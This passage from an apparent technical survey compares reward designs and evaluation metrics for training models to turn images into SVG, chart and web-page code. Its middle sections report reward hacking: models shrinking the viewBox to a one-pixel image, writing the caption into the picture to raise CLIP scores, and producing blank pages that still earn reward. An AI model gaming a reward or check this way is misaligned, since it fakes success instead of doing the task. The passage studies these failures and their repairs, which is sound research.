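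| Emoji | 6.39 → 4.93 | 81.85 → 73.87 | 90.99 → 93.50 | 24.12 → 21.05 |
| Fonts | 7.71 → 4.73 | 88.88 → 88.11 | 91.12 → 93.73 | 10.27 → 7.36 |
| Icons | 6.16 → 7.38 | 88.34 → 81.64 | 85.22 → 90.04 | 13.37 → 12.05 |

On SVG-Stack-Hard, all four scores improve, and the model slightly overtakes the tracing program VTracer on each. Its files go from about 2,800 tokens longer than the originals to about 250 longer, and are now far shorter than VTracer's. The improvement is large given that the reinforcement stage used only about 16,000 images.

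On all the other test sets, DINO similarity rises while SSIM falls, by 8 points on emoji and 7 on icons. SSIM may be the more independent measure because no part of the reward used it. DreamSim, which forms part of the reward, combines the outputs of three networks, including the second version of DINO, which also computes the DINO score.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the result on icons to the pictures, which are mostly thin black lines on white. Small misalignments change MSE and SSIM sharply on such drawings, as they did for the displaced line, so the researchers consider both scores less reliable there. That explains why the scores are sensitive, but not why the model's supervised version scored better on the same icons. The supervised version may have left out more of the thin strokes, since both scores can be better for a missing line than for a misplaced one. The explanation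 fits the emoji less well, because their MSE improved while their SSIM fell. Asking people to compare the two versions' icons would show whether the drawings improved.

To find out which terms mattered, the researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different combinations and tested it on SVG-Stack-Hard.

| Reward | MSE (lower is better) | SSIM | DINO similarity | LPIPS (lower is better) |
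|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.48 | 78.40 | 92.60 | 17.44 |
| Pixel term | 4.77 | 88.25 | 95.85 | 10.90 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 87.90 | 95.90 | 11.30 |
| Pixel term on pictures and edges | 4.50 | 88.25 | 95.65 | 10.95 |
| All terms | 4.55 | 88.45 | 96.00 | 10.75 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that pixel rewards lower MSE but produce a weaker match in meaning, as measured by DINO similarity. Their results point that way, but the differences are tiny. Training with the pixel term alone raises DINO similarity by more than 3 points over no reinforcement learning and ends 0.15 below the full reward. Training on DreamSim alone, which never compares pixels directly, reduces MSE almost as much as the pixel term does. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to narrow such gaps. The various similarity rewards seem to push a model that already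 draws roughly the right picture in nearly the same direction.

### Higher rewards for worse drawings

Reinforcement learning also finds outputs that raise the reward without improving the drawing, which researchers call reward hacking. Rodriguez and colleagues describe three cases.

The most notable case involves the `viewBox`, an attribute that sets the coordinate system of an SVG file. The training program used it to decide how many pixels to render, then resized the reference image to match. The model learned to write `viewBox="0 0 1 1"`, which produces a tiny image. Shrinking the reference image to the same size removes nearly all its detail, which makes the two easy to match and raises the reward. At a single pixel, neither image has any variance, and a program that guards against division by zero would turn both into zeros and give the pixel term the full score of 1, whatever the colours.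 The researchers fixed this by always rendering at the size and proportions of the reference image.

This hack exploited the code around the score, since even a correct DreamSim or MSE calculation is useless when it compares two one-pixel images. The repair works because the model can no longer choose the image size.

The length term caused a different failure. In some runs, the files became shorter and shorter until the model collapsed and its output became unusable. Under its formula, the length term gives the full 1 to any file at or below half the original length, so it does nothing to stop further shrinking. The researchers tried giving files below half length a fixed reward of −1, but found it more stable to set the length term's weight to 0.1 early in training and raise it gradually once the model no longer favoured very short files.

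In the third case, the model drew from a written description, and CLIP measured how well the picture matched the words. The model wrote the description into the picture as text, and CLIP gave the result a high score. Rodriguez and colleagues now remove such text before rendering and add a vision-language judge to the reward. *RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that using CLIP and aesthetic scores as rewards for drawing from descriptions leads to reward hacking.

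These hacks are easy to recognise in the output but harder to identify from a reward curve. *Visual-ERM* (2026) reports that, in training on charts, rewards based on text or image similarity rise quickly and then flatten, and interprets this as a sign of reward hacking. A flat curve could also mean that the model has learned what it can, so distinguishing the two requires looking at the drawings.

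### Blank pages that earn a reward

Diagrams are mostly white, so a blank page already resembles them. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Back2Struct*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to redraw diagrams as SVG files that open in PowerPoint. After supervised training on about 73,000 diagrams from three sources, they trained the model with GRPO on 4,000 diagrams from two of those sources, with four attempts per image.

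Yan and colleagues originally computed the reward as a weighted sum of three terms: whether the file renders, how close its length is to the original's, and how similar the picture is. The model learned to produce short, nearly empty drawings that always rendered. The researchers attribute this to the fixed bonus for any file that renders and to the high similarity score that an empty picture still gets.

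An example with made-up weights shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose rendering and similarity each count for half of the reward, the length term is ignored, and a blank page has a similarity of 0.6. The blank page reliably earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A serious attempt with a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.95 when it renders. But after supervised training, only 56% of the model's files for the easiest diagrams rendered, and at that rate the attempt earns 0.53 on average.

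The repaired reward has two parts. The researchers measure similarity as the cosine between DINO embeddings, with negative values counted as 0, and subtract the floor score of a blank canvas for that particular diagram:

R_similarity = (sim − sim_blank) / (1 − sim_blank)

A negative result counts as 0. A drawing with a similarity of 0.9 and a floor of 0.6 gets 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, a blank page gets 0, and a perfect copy gets 1. The program then multiplies this score by 1 if the file renders and by 0 if it doesn't, so rendering alone earns nothing. In the example, the blank page now gets 0 and the serious attempt averages 0.42. The new reward has no length term, because an almost empty file scores near zero and a file that never finishes fails to render. *GeoSVG-RL* (2026) trains models to draw diagrams from text and computes part of its reward from the parsed code. It uses a similar check to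 keep malformed files from earning a positive reward.

Yan and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 diagrams kept out of training. The table gives the results for the easiest third. Failed renders count as a DINO similarity of 0 and an LPIPS of 1, so the averages for the files that did render can be calculated. The last two columns show these averages.

| Training | Files that render | DINO similarity, all files | DINO similarity, rendered files | LPIPS, rendered files (lower is better) |
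|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 56.0% | 0.487 | 0.869 | 0.398 |
| Summed reward | 74.4% | 0.518 | 0.697 | 0.584 |
| Multiplied reward with floor subtraction | 84.0% | 0.638 | 0.760 | 0.519 |

The multiplied reward beats the summed one on every measure for easy, medium and hard diagrams. On hard diagrams, the render success rate is 27.0% after supervised training alone, 40.5% with the summed reward and 55.0% with the multiplied reward. When a language model's judgment replaced the similarity term in the summed reward, only 55.7% of the files for easy diagrams rendered, about the same as after supervised training alone. On hard diagrams, 23.4% rendered, fewer than before reinforcement learning.

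The last two columns show that the average rendered copy became less similar to its reference image. Part of this is a selection effect, since the diagrams that render only after reinforcement learning are probably harder. If the files that rendered before reinforcement learning kept their average of 0.869, the additional ones would average about 0.54 under the multiplied reward and 0.17 under the summed reward. So the repair mostly got more files to render with something recognisable on them, and did not make the typical rendered copy more faithful than the supervised model's.

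Yan and colleagues also compare their model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on rendered files alone, and report that it does better overall. In that comparison, their model scores 0.869 on DINO similarity and 0.401 on LPIPS for the easy diagrams. Yan and colleagues do not explain why these scores match the supervised model in the table rather than the one after reinforcement learning.

### Does the experiment isolate the floor subtraction?

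The increase from 74.4% to 84.0% reflects at least two changes, because the researchers replaced the sum with a product and also dropped the length term. They say the gap isolates the effect of multiplying because both versions share the same components, but their table lists the length term only for the summed version. They also don't say whether the summed version already subtracted the floor. If it did, the comparison doesn't show the effect of the subtraction, and if it didn't, the gap reflects three changes.

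GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so subtracting the floor should matter when some files fail to render. Suppose that in a group of four files, two fail to render, one draws a blank page and one has a similarity of 0.9, again with a floor of 0.6. If the program multiplies by the render check but doesn't subtract the floor, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.9. The blank page's reward is above the average of 0.375, so the model learns to write more blank pages. With the floor subtracted, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.75, and the blank page's reward is below the average of about 0.19.

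If all four files render and each is at least as similar to the reference as a blank page, subtracting the floor lowers every similarity by the same amount, which the comparison with the group average cancels. Dividing by 1 − 0.6 makes the differences 2.5 times larger but doesn't change their order. The floor subtraction should therefore matter most early in training and on hard diagrams, where many files fail. Four runs on the same data, one for each combination of subtraction or no subtraction and sum or product, would separate the effects.

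This may also explain why RLRF does not report a collapse into blank pages, even though it adds its reward terms and subtracts no floor. It trains on images chosen for their rich visual detail, and a blank page resembles these much less than it resembles a flowchart.

The same floor can distort a benchmark. The StarVector evaluation substitutes a white image for any file that fails to render and pads wide drawings with white to make them square. For one wide diagram, Yan and colleagues found that the white image had an SSIM of 0.9088. In another example, the white image scored better than the model's rendered drawing on both SSIM and LPIPS. They now use a black image for failures and stretch each picture to a square instead of padding it.

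### When doing nothing is the best edit

In some tasks, a model can score well by returning its input unchanged. In the *VectorEdits* benchmark (Kuchař, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025), a model receives an SVG file and a written instruction, such as moving all the sand in an hourglass to the top half, and has to return the edited file. A program renders the result and compares it with a target picture. The paper also scores two trivial answers, the unedited file and a white image, which the table shows alongside three of the five models tested. MSE uses pixel values from 0 to 255.

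| Output | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity | MSE (lower is better) | Invalid files out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file, unedited | 0.963 | 0.901 | 10,488 | 0 |
| White image | 0.719 | 0.264 | 17,262 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.904 | 0.806 | 8,526 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.909 | 0.833 | 9,627 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.920 | 0.844 | 11,194 | 278 |

All five models score lower than the unedited file on both embedding measures. If these scores served as a reward, a model would be rewarded for returning its input and ignoring the instruction.

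Kuchař and colleagues conclude that the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, do no better than leaving the file unedited. The models appear to do slightly better on MSE, where GPT-4o mini has 19% less pixel error than the unedited file and Llama 4 Maverick has 8% less. The way the researchers built the data explains much of the difference. They paired icons from the same collection whose CLIP similarity exceeded a threshold, then had a vision-language model write an instruction that would turn one icon into the other. The unedited file therefore already has a high CLIP similarity to the target, so the embedding scores leave little room for improvement. A model that makes the right change but slightly distorts the rest of the icon can lose more than it gains.

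Subtracting a floor wouldn't make CLIP similarity a usable reward here. With the unedited file as the floor, GPT-4o mini's average becomes (0.904 − 0.963) / (1 − 0.963), or about −1.6, which the Back2Struct formula would count as 0. If every attempt in a group got 0, GRPO would have no differences to learn from. A better test would score only the part of the picture the instruction should change and check separately that the rest stayed the same, as *Same Pixels, Different Documents* does with its part-level edits.

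### Shapes that add nothing to the picture

A reward based only on the picture does not penalize invisible shapes. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *RefineSVG* that during reinforcement learning their model tended to stack redundant elements, which made the code longer without improving the drawing.

RefineSVG draws each picture twice. After the first attempt, a program compares the rendering with the reference image and produces a heat map of the differences in brightness, colour and edges. The model receives the reference image, its own rendering and the heat map, and then writes a corrected file. The reward depends only on the corrected file:

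R = 0.3 · exp(−3 · MSE) + 0.5 · DINO similarity + 0.2 · R_length

DINO similarity counts as 0 if it is below 0.3, and a file that fails to render gets −0.5. The length term, designed to discourage redundancy, equals 1 for any file up to 1.5 times as long as the original, then falls smoothly to 0 at three times the original length. Unlike RLRF's length term, it doesn't reward shortening a file that is already as long as the original.

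After supervised training, the larger RefineSVG model wrote an average of 8,910 tokens per picture. After the whole procedure it wrote 634, and its MSE fell from 0.412 to 0.060. The researchers did not test the model without the length term, so these results don't show how much that term contributed. The supervised model's average MSE of 0.412 also suggests that its files often failed and were heavily penalised, because filling a canvas with the mean colour never gives an MSE above 0.25 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

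Liu and colleagues interpret the shorter files as the result of removing redundancy rather than blind shortening, but some detail may have been lost too. Given how they sampled their 1,000 test pictures, the original files must average at least 1,046 tokens in RefineSVG's vocabulary. The larger model's files are at most about 60% as long as the originals, and the smaller model's, at 319 tokens, at most about 30%. The penalty for failed renders is one plausible cause of the shortening, since a longer file gives the model more chances to make a fatal mistake.

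Training without the second attempt gave weaker results, with the larger model's DINO similarity falling from 0.921 to 0.880. Seeing its own errors while drawing therefore helps the model beyond what it learned from the reward.

### Rewarding each drawing command

With a single reward for the final picture, every token in a good file receives the same credit, including tokens that drew a useless shape or even made the picture worse. Kaduri and colleagues changed this by rendering the unfinished drawing after each command. Let Fⱼ be the similarity to the reference image after command j, measured with RLRF's pixel term. The credit for the command is the change it causes:

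Δⱼ = Fⱼ − Fⱼ₋₁

The painting program at the top of EASEL's scale learned from a similar difference, measured after its strokes. IR4RL credits the tokens that lead up to a command, multiplying the credit by 0.9 for each token of distance, so a change ten tokens later counts for about a third of its full value. A shape that changes no pixels gets no credit. The researchers add ten times this credit to the usual advantage from the final picture. They keep that advantage because a model could otherwise make steady progress and stop too early.

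They tested the method by training OmniSVG, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write SVG, on only 700 images. The table gives results for illustrations from a separate benchmark.

| Training | MSE (lower is better) | SSIM | DINO similarity | LPIPS (lower is better) | Tokens per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.11 | 89.70 | 85.48 | 22.26 | 11,300 |
| Reward for the final picture | 5.08 | 88.97 | 92.85 | 16.89 | 5,700 |
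| Reward for each command | 2.27 | 92.68 | 95.89 | 12.28 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 94.22 | 97.48 | 9.79 | 2,500 |

The second row of results is odd because a reward computed from pixels raises DINO similarity by 7 points but hardly changes MSE. The reward measures correlation, which ignores overall brightness and contrast, so a model can increase its reward without reducing MSE much.

Combining the two kinds of credit improves every score and shortens the files by more than half compared with the final reward alone. To test whether a length penalty could do the same, Kaduri and colleagues added RLRF's length term to the ordinary reward with weights from 0.3 to 20. A moderate weight shortened the files and improved several scores, but heavy weights damaged the drawings. No weight matched the quality of the new method, which also doesn't need the original file's length.

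In 1,500 comparisons, 30 participants also chose which copy better matched the reference image. They picked the combined method's copy 74.0% of the time against training on the final picture and 60.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. Rendering after every command takes about half of the training time, but the combined method still did better than training on the final picture when both had the same number of hours.

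In another test, the researchers let each model draw every picture several times and kept the attempt with the highest reward. The trained model's lead shrank as they allowed more attempts. They infer that training mostly increases the chance of good drawings that the original model could already produce but rarely did.

Training on image similarity does not change the kinds of elements in the files. OmniSVG writes only paths, as tracing programs do, whichever reward it is trained on. Neither RLRF nor IR4RL tests whether someone can move or recolour one part of the finished drawing. A reward computed from the code could measure such properties, and GeoSVG-RL includes one for using meaningful shapes instead of fragments. Charts raise a more basic problem, because a bar that is a few pixels too short shows the wrong value. Unlike RLRF's reward, the one in *Chart2SVG* (2026) therefore gives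 precise geometry more weight than similarity in overall meaning.

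## Copying charts: near-perfect similarity with wrong data

A chart represents data by position, so a small placement error can make the data wrong. Suppose a black-and-white bar chart of 400 by 300 pixels has a vertical axis that runs from 0 to 50 over 200 pixels, so each unit takes up 4 pixels. A bar that should show 30 is 120 pixels tall and 40 wide. If a model draws it 12 pixels too short, the bar shows 27, a 10% error, yet only 480 of the 120,000 pixels differ. The MSE is 0.004 and the PSNR is 24 dB.

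If the model gets every value right but draws the whole chart 3 pixels too far to the right, at least 3,600 pixels differ for five bars averaging 120 pixels in height, and the PSNR falls to about 15 dB. This harmless shift produces more than seven times the error of the mistake that falsifies the data.

Small errors in lettering can also make the data wrong. If the copy numbers the axis from 0 to 500 instead of 0 to 50, every value becomes ten times too large, but the picture changes only by an extra zero on each nonzero label.

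### ChartMimic's two scores

In a chart-to-code task, a model receives a picture of a chart and writes a program, usually in Python, that redraws it. Much of the research uses a benchmark called ChartMimic. *ChartEval* (Goswami, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on grading charts automatically, describes ChartMimic as a collection of 22 common chart types from academic documents and scientific papers. The benchmark has a direct task, copying the chart, and a customised task, drawing new data in the same style.

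ChartMimic gives each copy two scores out of 100 and averages them. For the low-level score, a program traces the plotting code as it runs, records the text, layout, chart types and colours it produces, and compares them with the reference code's. For the high-level score, a GPT model grades the copy against the original picture.

No part of the low-level score covers data values, so in the direct task only the GPT grader can penalise a bar of the wrong height. *From Charts to Code* (2025) presents a later benchmark, Chart2Code, that does score data, and reports results for 29 models. The project's web page, CSU-JPG's *What's new with Chart2Code benchmark*, lists data as one of the eight parts of the code-level results.

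### Why an embedding overlooks a misplaced bubble

*Visual-ERM* has the clearest example of a wrong chart with a high similarity score. A copy of a bubble chart has a DINO similarity above 0.99 to its reference image, although its colour bar (the strip that explains what the colours mean), bubble positions and y-axis all contain errors. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often the score misses such errors.

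The cause is how the networks were trained. For DINO, a program cut several pieces from each picture at different positions and scales and altered their colours, and the network learned to give them matching embeddings. This taught it to recognise a dog anywhere in the frame, partly by discarding the dog's position. CLIP learned from captions, and a caption like "bubble chart of income against life expectancy" fits a chart equally well after half the bubbles have moved.

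This tolerance does little harm with icons, and in the StarVector study DINO similarity agreed fairly well with people's choices among icons and diagrams. In a chart, however, the details the network discards are the data. A single cosine score also doesn't show which element is wrong.

The Visual-ERM experiments already included a version of the obvious remedy, finer resolution. Their DINO reward splits large images into smaller tiles to make the comparison more precise. This made training slow, at 0.24 hours per step, compared with 0.17 hours for a reward model with more than twenty times as many parameters.

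### A model that lists the faults

That larger reward model is Visual-ERM itself, short for Visual Equivalence Reward Model. It is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, that the researchers trained to compare two pictures and write a list of discrepancies. For charts, each entry has four fields:

- a category, which is structure, data, text or style
- a severity from 1 to 3
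- a location, such as "legend" or "left subplot title"
- a short description

A slightly different shade of a colour has severity 1, a missing axis label 2, and a reversed trend or a misleading scale 3.

The training data consists of about 340,000 pairs of pictures: 104,000 of charts, 125,000 of tables and 111,000 of SVG drawings. Larger models produced some of the faulty copies by inserting errors into correct code. Others came from a weaker model's genuine attempts to copy the picture, so their errors resemble those a model makes during training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then listed the discrepancies in each pair. The researchers discarded entries that referred to parts missing from the picture or that conflicted with the correct code.

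To turn a list into a reward, a program adds up the severities to get a total S, then divides by the largest total in the batch, S_max:

R = 1 + (1 − S / S_max)

Code that renders gets a bonus of 1, and code that fails to render gets a reward of 0. If four charts have totals of 0, 2, 5 and 8, their rewards are 2, 1.75, 1.375 and 1. The model learning to draw charts then trains with GRPO, making eight attempts at each picture.

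Adding up severities could make an empty chart score better than a careful copy. A copy with five trivial flaws would total 5, while an empty chart would total only 3 if the reward model listed a single flaw, "everything is missing". The researchers don't report how Visual-ERM grades empty charts, but nothing in their results suggests this kind of collapse, since the charts improved on both of ChartMimic's scores. The bonus for rendering matters little, since removing it in a test on tables lowered the average result only from 79.5 to 79.0.

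### What each reward achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B separately with DINO similarity and with Visual-ERM as the reward. The table shows the ChartMimic results. The first three score columns are for the direct task, and the last averages the overall scores of both tasks.

| Training | Code that runs | Low-level score | High-level score | Average of both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 82.2% | 62.7 | 72.7 | 69.6 |
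| DINO reward | 90.8% | 71.1 | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| Visual-ERM reward | 92.5% | 74.4 | 84.6 | 78.0 |

Visual-ERM produces the larger gain, but the DINO reward alone provides 6.5 of the 8.4 points. In their summary, the researchers say that rewards based on text or image embeddings do not consistently improve the model and that the gains in reward are illusory. That is hard to reconcile with the chart results, where the model trained with DINO improved on every reported measure. A reward that can give 0.99 to a wrong chart can still be useful in training if most of the model's charts are wrong in more obvious ways.

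Much of the improvement comes from the generated code running successfully more often. If failed programs count as zero in both scores, dividing the overall score by the share of programs that ran gives the average score for rendered charts. On the direct task, this average rises from 82.4 without reinforcement learning to 84.3 with the DINO reward and 85.9 with Visual-ERM. These differences likely understate the improvement, because the charts that render only after training are probably harder. Still, they suggest that neither reward changed the typical rendered chart much.

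The researchers' summary fits their other tasks better.

| Task and starting model | Before | DINO reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Charts, VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| SVG drawings, VinciCoder-8B | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

In the table task, a model turns a picture of a table into Markdown, a plain-text format. The DINO reward made the model much worse at this, lowering its average by 11.5 points. The researchers explain that tables consist mostly of precise text and layout, while charts still give DINO useful visual cues. Replacing an 8 with a 3, for example, makes a cell wrong but barely changes how the page looks.

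Comparing the code did not solve the problem either. The usual measure for tables, tree-edit-distance similarity (TEDS), is based on the number of changes needed to turn one table's markup into the other's. Training the model with TEDS as the reward raised its TEDS score by only 0.3 points and lowered its average across all measures from 76.8 to 74.8. In one example, a table with wrong numbers and misarranged headers had a TEDS of 0.92.

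VinciCoder already drew SVGs well after supervised training. Further training with the DINO reward raised its CLIP similarity slightly, from 92.5 to 92.7, but lowered its SSIM from 81.1 to 76.9 and worsened its LPIPS from 19.2 to 23.3. The drawings kept their general meaning but lost precision, which an embedding reward can miss. The researchers suggest that embedding rewards may give too little guidance to a model that is already good, which would also explain why the DINO reward helped the weaker chart models.

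Visual-ERM's lists of faults can also help a model improve its charts without any training. Over three rounds of revision, Qwen3-VL-8B's average ChartMimic score fell from 69.6 to 65.7 when it criticised its own work, but rose to 77.6 when it received Visual-ERM's lists. That was almost as high as after reinforcement learning, and combining reinforcement learning with the lists raised the average to 81.1.

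### Who labelled the data and who grades the result

GPT-5-mini generated Visual-ERM's training labels, and a GPT model assigns half of each ChartMimic score. The two may have similar biases, so training a model with Visual-ERM could raise its ChartMimic score without improving its charts. The low-level score provides a check because a program computes it from the plotting code. On the direct task, that score rose by 11.7 points with Visual-ERM and 8.4 with DINO, so shared biases can't account for Visual-ERM's whole lead.

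The overlap is larger in VC-RewardBench, the researchers' benchmark for how well models spot discrepancies. It contains 1,335 pairs of pictures, 595 of them charts. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each proposed lists of errors for a pool of 4,500 pairs, and human reviewers with doctoral-level training merged and filtered the lists. Each tested model lists the errors it finds, and a language model matches them to the reference list, since the same error can be described in many ways. GPT-5-mini helped draft the reference lists, and the main results are identical to those reported with GPT-5-mini as the matching model, although the researchers write that it plays no role at evaluation time.

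The choice of matching model makes little difference: Visual-ERM's average F1 ranges from 40.8 to 43.0 out of 100 across four models. F1 combines the share of its listed faults that are real with the share of real faults that it lists. An advantage from GPT-5-mini's part in the reference lists is harder to rule out, because Visual-ERM learned from the same model what counts as a fault and how to describe it.

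Even with that possible advantage, Visual-ERM detects errors imperfectly. Its F1 is 42.1, just above Gemini 3 Flash's 40.6 and well above GPT-5.2's 32.7, while the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scores 5.3. The training reward depends only on the total severity, and on charts Visual-ERM's totals correlate with the reference totals at 0.61, compared with 0.65 for GPT-5.2.

### Chart2SVG's case for pixels

The researchers behind *Chart2SVG* drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. Because exact placement matters more in a chart than general meaning, they left embeddings out of their reward and built its visual part from three pixel measures:

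R_visual = (foreground overlap + SSIM + PSNR / 40) / 3

They adapted all three scores. For the foreground overlap, a program marks every pixel darker than a near-white threshold as foreground. It widens the copy's foreground by 2 pixels on each side, counts the pixels it shares with the reference foreground, and divides by the combined area of the two foregrounds before widening. SSIM compares the two images as a whole after a slight blur, instead of averaging over thousands of small windows. They divide PSNR by 40 dB and cap the result at 1.

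These changes fix the problem with the black line on a white canvas, where MSE and ordinary SSIM gave a blank page a better score than a line 2 pixels out of place. The formulas give the following results for that drawing.

| Copy of the line drawing | Foreground overlap | SSIM, whole image | PSNR / 40 | Visual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line 2 pixels to the side | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
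| Blank white page | 0 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The blank page no longer gets a high SSIM score, because there are no longer thousands of empty windows to raise the average. The widened foreground also gives the model a signal as a line gets closer to the correct position, with overlap rising from 0 at 4 pixels away to 0.25 at 3 pixels and 0.50 at 2 pixels.

In an experiment with the 4-billion-parameter version of the model, removing the foreground term from the reward raised the failure rate on a test set of real-world charts from 0.5% to 9.9%. A chart counts as a failure if it doesn't render or if background fills more than 97% of the image, so some of the extra failures may be nearly blank pages.

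Foreground overlap is a poor measure by itself because a copy can cover the right area with the wrong shapes. After reinforcement learning, the model's overlap fell from 0.38 to 0.26, but its PSNR rose from 6.8 dB to 14.0 dB.

Matching a chart's pixels partly matches its structure, because the position of a bar's top edge represents a data value. Pixel measures therefore keep information that an embedding discards. However, the experiments don't include a version trained with an embedding reward, so they don't show that pixel measures work better for training.

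A copy can also get high pixel scores without preserving the chart's structure. On the real-world charts, Adobe Illustrator's tracing tool beat the larger Chart2SVG model on PSNR (15.8 compared with 14.2 dB) and SSIM (0.74 compared with 0.70), although Illustrator's files consist mainly of fitted curves and the researchers found their text illegible or missing. The pixel measures can disagree with one another. On charts from the plotting library Plotly, Gemini 2.5 Flash had better PSNR and SSIM than either version of Chart2SVG, but both versions had better foreground overlap.

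The researchers then tested the data itself with a rule-based program that read the values from the geometry of each SVG file and compared them with the originals. The larger Chart2SVG model's file had the right number of values for 67% of bar charts, but the accuracy of those values was only 18%. Its accuracy was 22% for line charts and 13% for pie charts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 15% for bar charts, 22% for line charts and 17% for pie charts. Some of the errors may come from the program that reads the files, but the researchers say their model puts visual fidelity ahead of recovering the data table.

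### Do image, code and human scores agree?

*From Pixel to Coding* offers the largest comparison of the different kinds of score. Its benchmark, FigCodeBench, has 6,194 figures to reproduce in Python, Matlab, R or LaTeX. The paper compares the image scores of 24 models with the average grades given by the benchmark's three vision-language judges.

Image scores and judges' grades mostly rank the models in a similar order. In Python, the rank correlation with the judges is 0.77 for PSNR, 0.79 for SSIM and −0.74 for LPIPS, which is negative because lower LPIPS scores are better. In LaTeX, which is hardest for the models, the correlations are weaker, at 0.53, 0.55 and −0.63.

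These correlations compare 24 models' average similarity scores with their average grades from the judges, and failed programs count against a model in both. A model whose code often fails therefore ranks low on both, however good its successful figures are. This effect could be strong. In the published Matlab results, the share of programs that ran has a rank correlation of 0.79 with the judges' grades, about the same as PSNR (0.80) and SSIM (0.76). LPIPS has a stronger correlation (−0.89), so it carries more information than the share of programs that ran.

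Claude Opus 4.7 is an exception to the general agreement. Its Python code ran 99% of the time and the judges placed it among the top six models, but it ranked 19th of 24 on LPIPS. Its code also differed from the reference code, scoring 0.31 on a measure of shared plotting operations, compared with 0.65 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers see this as evidence that it writes programs in its own way. They left code scores out of the comparison with the judges because those scores don't directly reflect how the finished figure looks.

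To check the judges, twelve people with more than three years' experience making scientific figures graded 1,000 pairs of pictures on the same five criteria. The overall correlation between their grades and the judges' average was 0.83.

| What the grade covers | Correlation between judges and people |
|---|---|
| Chart type | 0.88 |
| Text | 0.86 |
| Layout | 0.82 |
| Data | 0.78 |
| Style | 0.75 |

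The judges agree least with people on style and data. Nearly all the models also did worst on data, even though the prompt lists the data sets behind each figure. The researchers did not compare image or code scores directly with the human grades.

Goswami and colleagues found much weaker agreement with human ratings, which they collected for 1,000 charts from each of four sources, including ChartMimic. For the correctness of ChartMimic charts, the correlations were 0.11 to 0.17 for SSIM, 0.24 to 0.27 for a GPT-4o grader, and 0.29 to 0.37 for CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity between programs. Their own system, ChartEval, reached 0.72 to 0.80. It uses a language model to turn the original chart and the copy into structured descriptions of their axes, labels and data points, then compares the descriptions, including the shares of elements that the copy invented and left out.

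The gap between 0.83 for one set of model judges and about 0.25 for another grader probably has several causes. FigCodeBench used three newer judges and pooled pictures from models of very different quality, which makes good and bad copies easy to tell apart. Goswami and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single model's output, where the copies differ less. They also broke down the results by correctness, completeness, invented content and omissions. ChartEval computes these same four quantities, which gives it an advantage over a general grade.

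FigCodeBench cautions that in some specialised figures a tiny geometric shift can reverse a physical or biological conclusion, and that a general-purpose judge may lack the expertise to penalise such a barely visible error.

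## Copying web pages from screenshots

In the usual task, a model receives a screenshot of a web page and writes HTML, which lists the page's elements, and CSS, which sets their colours, sizes and positions. The screenshot doesn't show how the page adapts to different screen sizes, whether its text can be selected or what its buttons do.

### One picture, four pages

Take a shop page of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with a heading, a price, a button on the right and a note about returns. A developer might write its elements like this:

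```
<body>
  <header><h1>Summer sale</h1></header>
  <main><p>Price: $49</p><button>Buy now</button></main>
  <footer><p>Returns accepted within 30 days</p></footer>
</body>
```

A model could copy a web page by writing nothing but an image tag that displays the screenshot itself. Every similarity score would be perfect, but nobody could select the text or click any buttons, and software that reads pages aloud to blind people would find no words. Few benchmarks let a model insert the whole screenshot, but a model that can use cropped pieces of it could still paste in a picture of a button instead of coding a working one.

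A copy can have real text but place every element at fixed coordinates measured from the screenshot. The CSS rule `position: absolute; left: 700px` puts a button exactly where the screenshot shows it, but on a phone 390 pixels wide the button is off the screen. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* lists this among the field's recurring difficulties, because the model has to infer from one screenshot how the layout should adapt to other screen sizes.

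A copied page can look right at every width and still have a button that does nothing useful. *Image2Struct*, a 2024 benchmark by Roberts, Lee and colleagues, includes an example of a model's page in which the button's script contains only a placeholder comment and a pop-up message announcing that the operation has been performed.

### Design2Code's five scores

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *Design2Code*, the benchmark that much of this research uses. They collected about 128,000 real web pages, filtered them automatically to 14,000, checked 7,000 of those by hand and kept 484. These come mostly from company sites, blogs and personal sites, and have 158 HTML tags on average.

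Design2Code deliberately tests how pages look. To make each reference page self-contained, the researchers deleted its scripts, vector icons and link addresses, and replaced its pictures with a placeholder. The prompt tells models that they needn't write scripts.

Four of its scores compare blocks of text. Si and colleagues found that free text-recognition software made too many errors, so their program locates the blocks through the HTML. It gives each piece of text its own colour, takes two extra screenshots and tracks the pixels that change. This method also usefully ignores words inside pictures, so the copy that consists of one big image would have no blocks to match.

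The program then pairs the blocks of the two pages so that the paired texts are as similar as possible overall. It discards pairs with a similarity below 0.5. It also tries merging neighbouring blocks, since one developer may split text into two paragraphs where another uses one.

Block match measures how much of the text the two pages share, weighted by area. If S is the area of a block, r a block in the reference page and g its partner in the copy, then

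block match = Σ [S(r) + S(g)] / (Σ [S(r) + S(g)] + area of all unmatched blocks)

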